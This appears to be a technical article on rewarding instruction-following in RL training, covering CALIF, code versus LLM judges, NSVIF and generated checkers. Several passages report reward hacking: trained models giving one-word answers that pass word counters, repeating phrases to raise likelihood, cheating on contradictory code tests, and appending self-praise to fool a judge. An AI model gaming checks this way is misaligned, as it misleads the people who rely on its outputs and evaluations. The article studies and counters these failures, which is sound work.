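*LIFT* takes a related approach by turning the content of the answer into constraints. One prompt, for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, requires a section in German that traces the tournament's origins. A script checks the language and an LLM judge checks the content. A response that meets only the formatting constraints gets a low reward.

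When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on these prompts, its median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words earned a high reward. The prompts call for longer documents than IFTrain's do, which could explain part of the difference. But the model's responses also did not collapse when the researchers trained it on prompts without an outline, which more closely resemble IFTrain's.

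### CALIF: adding the request to the reward

An intent check requires a language model to grade every response during training. Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which takes less compute. It uses the original model to estimate how naturally a response follows from the request.

They start with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c is the constraint and y is the response, then

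p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The left side is the probability of the response given both the request and the constraint. The last term, p(c | x), is the same for every response, so it can't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first part measures whether the response meets the constraint, which is roughly what the verifier checks. The second part, which IF-RLVR leaves out, measures how likely the response would be if the user had given only the request. "China" meets the constraint, but it's a very unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of a novel.

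A language model can calculate the second part, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. CALIF averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the response:

ℓ(y) = (1 / number of tokens) × sum of log p(each token | x and the tokens before it).

For the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token on IFBench was −1.50, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token. After IF-RLVR it was −5.91, or about 0.3% per token. The trained model's responses had become very unlikely replies to the requests, as measured by the original model's probabilities.

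#### Why not reward likelihood directly?

The researchers tried to solve this by adding a bonus that rises with the likelihood, but the model learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so each one raises the average likelihood. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell to 1.91, even lower than under ordinary IF-RLVR. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% in the original model's responses to 18% after this training.

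#### The two bounds

CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training starts, the original model writes two responses for each prompt:

- one to the request with the constraint, whose likelihood is ℓ₀
- one to the request alone, whose likelihood is ℓ₁

Both likelihoods are calculated as if the user had given only the request. The constrained response usually has the lower likelihood, because the constraint makes it less natural. Its likelihood is the lower bound, since a trained model should answer the request at least as well as the original model did under the same constraint. The likelihood of the original model's natural answer is the upper bound, because a more predictable response isn't necessarily better and may be repetitive.

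The reward has three parts:

| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| below ℓ₀ | the verifier's reward |
| from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | the verifier's reward plus 0.1, if the response meets at least one constraint |
| above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Occasionally ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, so there is no range between them. The response then gets the verifier's reward if its likelihood is at most ℓ₁, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, ℓ₀ is −1.8 and ℓ₁ is −1.0. Four responses might get these rewards:

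| Response | Constraint | Likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single word | met | −6.0 | 1 |
| a full answer | met | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| a full answer | broken | −1.4 | 0 |
| one phrase, repeated many times | met | −0.4 | 0 |

The single word still gets a reward of 1, and a full answer gets only a small bonus on top. Even a small bonus can matter because GRPO compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt, and its usual version divides the differences by the spread of those rewards. If four responses get 1.1 and four get 1, the division makes the gap between them as large as the gap between passing and failing when half the responses fail. This may be why the size of the bonus made little difference when the researchers tried values from 0.001 to 1. All of them improved constraint satisfaction while preserving quality.

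#### Results

Across the five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and average quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part of the method contributes:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Likelihood | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
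| direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model went back to very short answers. Without the upper bound, its answers became longer and more predictable, and their quality fell. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model could not replace the bounds. When the penalty was strong enough to keep IF-RLVR's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point, to 23.00%.

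CALIF also helped with constraints that its verifiers didn't cover. On three benchmarks that use LLM judges and detailed criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in only 14. IF-RLVR produced the highest formatting score in four of the five settings, which is unsurprising because formatting most resembles the training constraints.

The method needs no extra model because developers usually already keep a copy of the original during training. Replacing the likelihood bonus with one from an LLM judge usually produced higher quality than CALIF, but lower constraint satisfaction in every case tested.

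CALIF improved constraint satisfaction by an average of 7.66 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 17.95. It also depends on the original model answering requests well, since that model's responses set the likelihood range. And because likelihood measures how natural an answer is, not whether it's true, a fluent mistake could fall inside the range and receive the bonus.

### Is the loss of quality avoidable?

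Some constraints would make almost any answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give another example, a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. It can mention the eggs only once and may be hard to follow. A model that learns to obey such constraints has to give up some quality to do what the user asked.

To examine this, Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the original model had failed and the trained model passed. They also looked at prompts where both had passed. These are the average changes in quality:

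| Training | Failed before, passes now | Passed before, passes now |
|---|---|---|
| IF-RLVR | −2.05 | −1.26 |
| CALIF | −0.28 | +0.01 |

In the first column, quality fell far less for CALIF's new passes than for IF-RLVR's, which suggests that most of IF-RLVR's loss was avoidable. But the two methods didn't fix the same prompts. IF-RLVR produced more new passes, and the extra ones may have involved harder constraints, for which any passing answer would have been worse.

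The second column is more convincing. For these prompts, the original model had already met the constraint with a better answer, so the constraint can't have forced the decline. For example, the original model explained the Python function in three sentences without using any word more than five times, and got a rating of 7. After IF-RLVR, it wrote "config". The model trained with CALIF passed with another full explanation, which also got a 7.

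All these quality ratings come from LLM judges, which can be biased. A preference for long answers, for instance, would exaggerate the decline after IF-RLVR. But the judge also gave very low ratings to the repetitive responses, which averaged 1,677 tokens, so it wasn't simply rewarding length. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared CALIF's responses directly with IF-RLVR's, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred CALIF's in 1,065 cases and IF-RLVR's in 222, with 213 ties. This is a useful check on the ratings, but it isn't independent, because the same model produced both. Some failures are clear without a judge, such as giving "config" as an explanation, but ratings from people would make the size of the decline more certain.

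A judge that rates a response against the request alone may also penalize something the user wanted. If the constraint is to put an emoji after every sentence, the judge could treat the emojis as poor style. This could explain some of the drop in the frontier models' ratings when the researchers added constraints. It matters less when comparing CALIF with IF-RLVR, since both answer the same prompts.

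The trained models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. A more capable model can more often write a good answer that meets a difficult constraint, so shortcuts would have less of an advantage. The five-number answer from DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that large models can also give empty answers that pass every check, but it doesn't show how often they do or whether training on verifiers is the cause.

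### Does learning one shortcut lead to others?

A model that learns to satisfy a word counter might also learn to cheat in other situations. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) provides text tasks for studying this. Each prompt reveals a flawed method of grading the answer. One task is to write a thank-you note, which is scored by how many words like "grateful" it contains. The model can write a sincere note or repeat such words to raise its score.

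In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used these tasks to test whether a model that learns to cheat on code also cheats more on text. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in programming environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. On one set of programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating solution could pass, its cheating rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after. On the text tasks the rate rose only slightly, but the model already cheated on those often, which left less room for an increase.

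The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, before exposing them to the same environments. They still learned to cheat on code, but continued to cheat less than gpt-oss-20b on the text tasks. The effect of training therefore seems to depend on how closely the new task resembles the old one. The experiment tested only transfer from code to text, so it leaves open whether a model that learns to game word counts and keyword checks would behave worse elsewhere.

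## When should a language model do the checking instead?

A script that counts words accepts "config" as an explanation of a Python function, while a language model can easily detect that the word explains nothing. Researchers therefore usually use code to check hard constraints, such as length, keywords and format, and a model to check soft ones, such as tone, relevance and meaning.

### Code, a model or both

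In June 2025, *VerIF* tested this division on pairs of responses to the same instruction. One response in each pair broke some of the constraints, and the checker had to pick the other. (The test set is also called IFBench, but it isn't Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark.) The hard constraints concerned length, format and keywords, and the soft ones concerned style and content. These are the percentages of correct choices:

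| Checker | Hard | Soft | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without reasoning | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Many of these scores are below the 50% that a coin toss would get, probably because a checker that gave both responses the same verdict got no credit. The models did worst on keywords and length, perhaps because they count poorly. Newer models probably count better, but they can't improve on a script that counts exactly.

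The researchers then used each kind of checker to train an early version of Tulu 3 on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. CFBench, in the last column, covers a much wider range of constraints than IFEval.

| Checker during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
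| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5 | 72.0 |

Training with code alone improved the IFEval score but lowered the CFBench score by four points. About 78% of the training constraints were soft, so the code did not check most of what the prompts required. Training with both checkers raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas training with code alone had lowered the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model. That score was much higher to begin with, though, so it had further to fall.

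### What a judge costs

*VerIF* used QwQ-32B on eight GPUs for the model's share of the checking, and scoring each batch of 512 responses still took about 180 seconds, or 80% of the training time. A judge with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate QwQ-32B, needed only one GPU and about 120 seconds. The model trained with this judge scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for the one trained with QwQ-32B.

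Xiao and colleagues timed the graders for LongWeave's tasks, processing one response at a time. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, running on eight GPUs:

| Task | Grader | Seconds, 1k-token version | Seconds, 8k-token version |
|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary; state machine | script | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| sales report | judge | 4.54 | 12.96 |
| biography | judge | 9.38 | 30.32 |
| news article | judge | 87.04 | 1,439.32 |

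The model wrote the longest news article in only 33 seconds, but the judge would need more than three days to grade all 200 articles of that length one by one. Each time comes from only one sample, and the time for news rose ninefold between the 4k and 8k versions, so the 8k time may reflect an unusually slow run. The researchers also ran several judgments in parallel for the actual benchmark.

### Replacing the judge

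When Xiao and colleagues had six models judge responses from Llama 3.1 8B, its biography score barely changed, but its scores on two other tasks depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Code fixing | News | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.64 | 19.95 | 59.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.76 | 20.29 | 60.66 |
| o3-mini | 45.20 | 10.40 | 59.87 |
| GPT-4o | 40.96 | 28.88 | 60.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.53 | 10.39 | 58.01 |
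| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 10.67 | 57.88 |

For news, GPT-4o gave a score almost three times as high as o3-mini's. A judge that gives a low score isn't necessarily weak, since o3-mini is a reasoning model and it agreed closely with the two smallest judges. Only human labels could show which judge was right.

The code-fixing scores are more surprising, because they come largely from a linter and a test of whether the program runs. The judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict on whether the response is a complete program that addresses the original code. Its instructions rule out refusals, unrelated programs, single corrected lines and placeholders.

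LongWeave uses a harmonic mean, so one low component can ruin the score. Suppose a set of repaired programs scores 0.9 for running, 0.8 for style and 0.9 for length, and the judge's acceptance rate is the fourth component. If the judge accepts 95% of the programs, the score is 0.88. If another judge accepts only 1% of the same programs, the score falls to 0.04, although the linter's reports haven't changed. The paper doesn't specify exactly how the judge's verdict enters the score, but if each rejection reduced a program's whole score to 0, the result would be even lower.

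The two smallest judges rejected nearly everything, possibly because they applied the question too strictly or answered in a form the scoring program couldn't parse. A script could probably answer most of the question. It could parse the response to confirm that it is valid Python, then check that it contains the same functions as the original. Correct repairs turn names like `LoadDataSource` into `load_data_source`, so the script would have to ignore capitalization and underscores when comparing names.

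### How accurate are newer judges?

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria that people had also judged. Some criteria applied to research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and others to records of coding agents at work averaging 49,400. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge accepts when the criterion is met and how often it rejects when it isn't, so a judge that always said yes would score 50%.

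Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding records, at 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing.

Judges often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, or added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain. Three of the leading judges shared only about a fifth of their errors, which suggests that combining different models could help. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking a majority vote helped, but going beyond three to five votes added little.

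Asking about several criteria at once saves money but can reduce accuracy. On the coding records, every model the researchers tested this way did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. *RubricEval* (2026) also found that judging criteria one at a time works better than judging a whole checklist. *VerIF* put all of a prompt's soft constraints into one call to save time, so its results may understate what a judge can do.

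A developer can also give the judge less text. In *LIFT*, each constraint applies to one section of a document, and the verdict depends only on that section. The judge still made many wrong verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels.

### Judges can be gamed too

A model can influence an LLM judge by praising its own work. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rewards from an LLM judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving higher rewards. A word counter can't be misled this way, because it only adds the remark's four words to the total.

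The researchers added two criteria to every prompt:

- the response must be clean, without odd additions such as long self-evaluations
- the response must be complete, with no cut-off final sentence

In one example, the prompt asked for jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the model followed each joke with a note about the requirements it met, then repeated the whole set several times. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. He et al. report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but they give examples rather than a measured rate.

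The judge started as an ordinary copy of Llama 4 Maverick, whose agreement with human experts, measured by F1, was 0.515. Training on the experts' written verdicts raised this to 0.656, and reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the experts then raised it to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.723 without any of this training.

Another example shows why a better judge doesn't replace a script. The prompt was for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the original judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points and rewrote the text over and over. The model trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation, which He and colleagues present as the better result. But this invitation has ten exclamation points, which one line of code would catch.

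### Solving the constraints together

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built NSVIF, a system that automatically divides the checking between scripts and an LLM judge. A language model splits the instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them. It then classifies each constraint as logical or semantic, which roughly corresponds to hard or soft, and writes a Python checker for each logical constraint and a short LLM-judge prompt for each semantic one. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts.

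The formula matters when constraints depend on each other. Suppose the notice about the desk lamp must have at most 50 words, sound cheerful and give either a price or a phone number. If it mentions a discount, it must also say when the discount ends:

```
A   at most 50 words               code
B   gives a price                  code
C   gives a phone number           code
D   mentions a discount            judge
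E   says when the discount ends    judge
F   sounds cheerful                judge

pass if   A and (B or C) and (if D then E) and F
```

A cheerful 45-word notice with a price, no phone number and no discount meets A, B and F but not C, D or E. It satisfies the formula, so it passes. Averaging the six verdicts would give this good notice a score of only 0.5.

To test NSVIF, the researchers built VIFBench, a set of 820 responses to writing instructions with two to ten constraints each. Of these responses, 391 follow their instructions and 429 don't. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

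| Checker | F1 | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| LLM judge with an automatically improved prompt | 67.1% | 41 | 173 |
| LLM judge that debates in three roles | 78.9% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF with the judge checking every constraint | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |

The ordinary judge accepted 347 of the 429 bad responses. Its F1 score was 69.1%, only slightly higher than the 64.6% a checker would get by accepting everything. Splitting up the instruction helped, and using code for the logical constraints added another 10.8 points.

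VIFBench probably favors this method, since eight of its constraint types are logical and only two, topic and tone, are semantic. Su and colleagues chose those two because they are less subjective than qualities like clarity. A model newer than GPT-4.1 might also be a better judge.

All 23 of NSVIF's false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checker, so the script tested the wrong text. Using ordinary code to pass the original text to the checker should prevent this. Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from wrong judgments on semantic constraints.

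NSVIF also needs a capable model to sort the constraints. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, while the same model scored 66.6% as an ordinary judge. GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. For instance, it treated topics as logical constraints and checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

Separate verdicts also help a model correct its response. In a test on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine responses in fewer than five attempts when NSVIF's feedback identified the broken constraints. When it was told only that a response had failed, it still hadn't corrected three of the nine after 15 attempts.

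### Letting a model write the checker

Having a model write the script combines some advantages of both methods. The developer runs the model once, and the script then gives fast, repeatable verdicts. But someone still has to check that the script is correct. *VerIF* used Qwen2.5-72B to write scripts for length, format and keywords, and the researchers found almost no errors when they checked the scripts by hand.

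Harder constraints need more work. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with responses already labelled as right or wrong. A language model writes several sets of Python checks, and the system runs them on the labelled responses. The model then studies examples of false passes and false fails, and revises the code. To decide which set to revise next, the system calculates

priority = F1 + α × E − β × N + γ × B.

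E is higher for sets that the system has rarely revised, and N is the number of checks in the set. B is 1 if the set correctly identifies more than half of the good responses and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. The constants α, β and γ set the weights. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set with the best F1 score, choosing a smaller one if the scores are close.

They tried this on responses to Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench:

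| Model that wrote the checks | F1, first draft | F1, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 |

The first drafts were much worse than *VerIF*'s scripts, probably because the task was harder. Each *VerIF* script tested one familiar constraint, while these sets of one to six functions had to cover all of IFBench's unusual ones. The labels used to calculate the F1 scores came from IFBench's own scripts, so a set that copied those scripts' mistakes would get a perfect score. The system also revised the checks using the same responses that it scored them on, although Gemini's set still reached 79.5 on responses from a different model.

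Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, went further and had models turn soft criteria, such as how convincing an argument is, into Python scoring functions. They tested how often the code gave a higher score to the better of two responses:

| Checker | Health answers | Arguments | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B judging by written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
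| best generated code | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest code took less than a hundredth of a second per query, and Qwen3-30B took 1.7 seconds. The last row overstates typical performance, however, because it gives the best of nine versions for each test. On health answers, even the best version did little better than chance. Some of the code also had mistakes. For example, one function had a stated maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to only 19.

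These functions can measure only features that tend to accompany a good argument. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to produce the features without the argument.

Other projects have people check the code. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a set of office tasks, a coding agent writes a checker from experts' criteria, then lists possible mismatches between the two. Experts inspect every rule for omissions, false passes and false fails. If code can't reliably check a criterion, they rewrite it as something observable in the finished file. The agent then regenerates the code, which could introduce new errors that go unnoticed unless someone inspects the final version too.

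*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allows generated code only for surface features, such as length, keywords and formatting. Its method validates each checker and stops any that run too long. The paper warns that developers may need to run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage anything else.

### Choosing a checker

A check often has two parts, finding the relevant passage and testing it, so it can sometimes use both a script and a model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), each criterion has a tag that determines how the system checks it. If the system can extract a definite value from the response, such as a time or a list, fixed rules compare that value with the right answer. Otherwise, an LLM judge decides.

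When a response must meet every constraint, a developer can save money by running the scripts first and sending only the responses that pass to the judge. The judge must still decide whether a response answers the request, as IFDecorator's intent check does.

| Property | Better checker | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| number of words, sentences or paragraphs | script | people and programs may count differently |
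| required or banned words | script | it may count a word that the response only mentions |
| JSON or another data format | parser | the format may be valid but the content wrong |
| first or last words | script | a heading or opening remark may cause a false fail |
| position in a list or dictionary | script | the prompt may not say whether to count from 0 or 1 |
| position in prose | script if dates or headings mark the parts, otherwise a judge | the checker may examine the wrong sentence or passage |
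| order of steps | script with the correct sequence | one early mistake may make many later steps wrong |
| code style | linter, with unit tests for function | code may pass because a rule has nothing to check |
| concrete rules for prose style | prose linter | exceptions may depend on the meaning |
| tone and clarity | judge | different judges may give very different scores |
| facts in separate fields | script | the answer key may be wrong or incomplete |
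| facts in prose | judge | padding may raise the score |
| invented facts | judge with a reliable source | the source may omit true facts |
| whether the response answers the request | judge | the response may influence the judge by praising itself |
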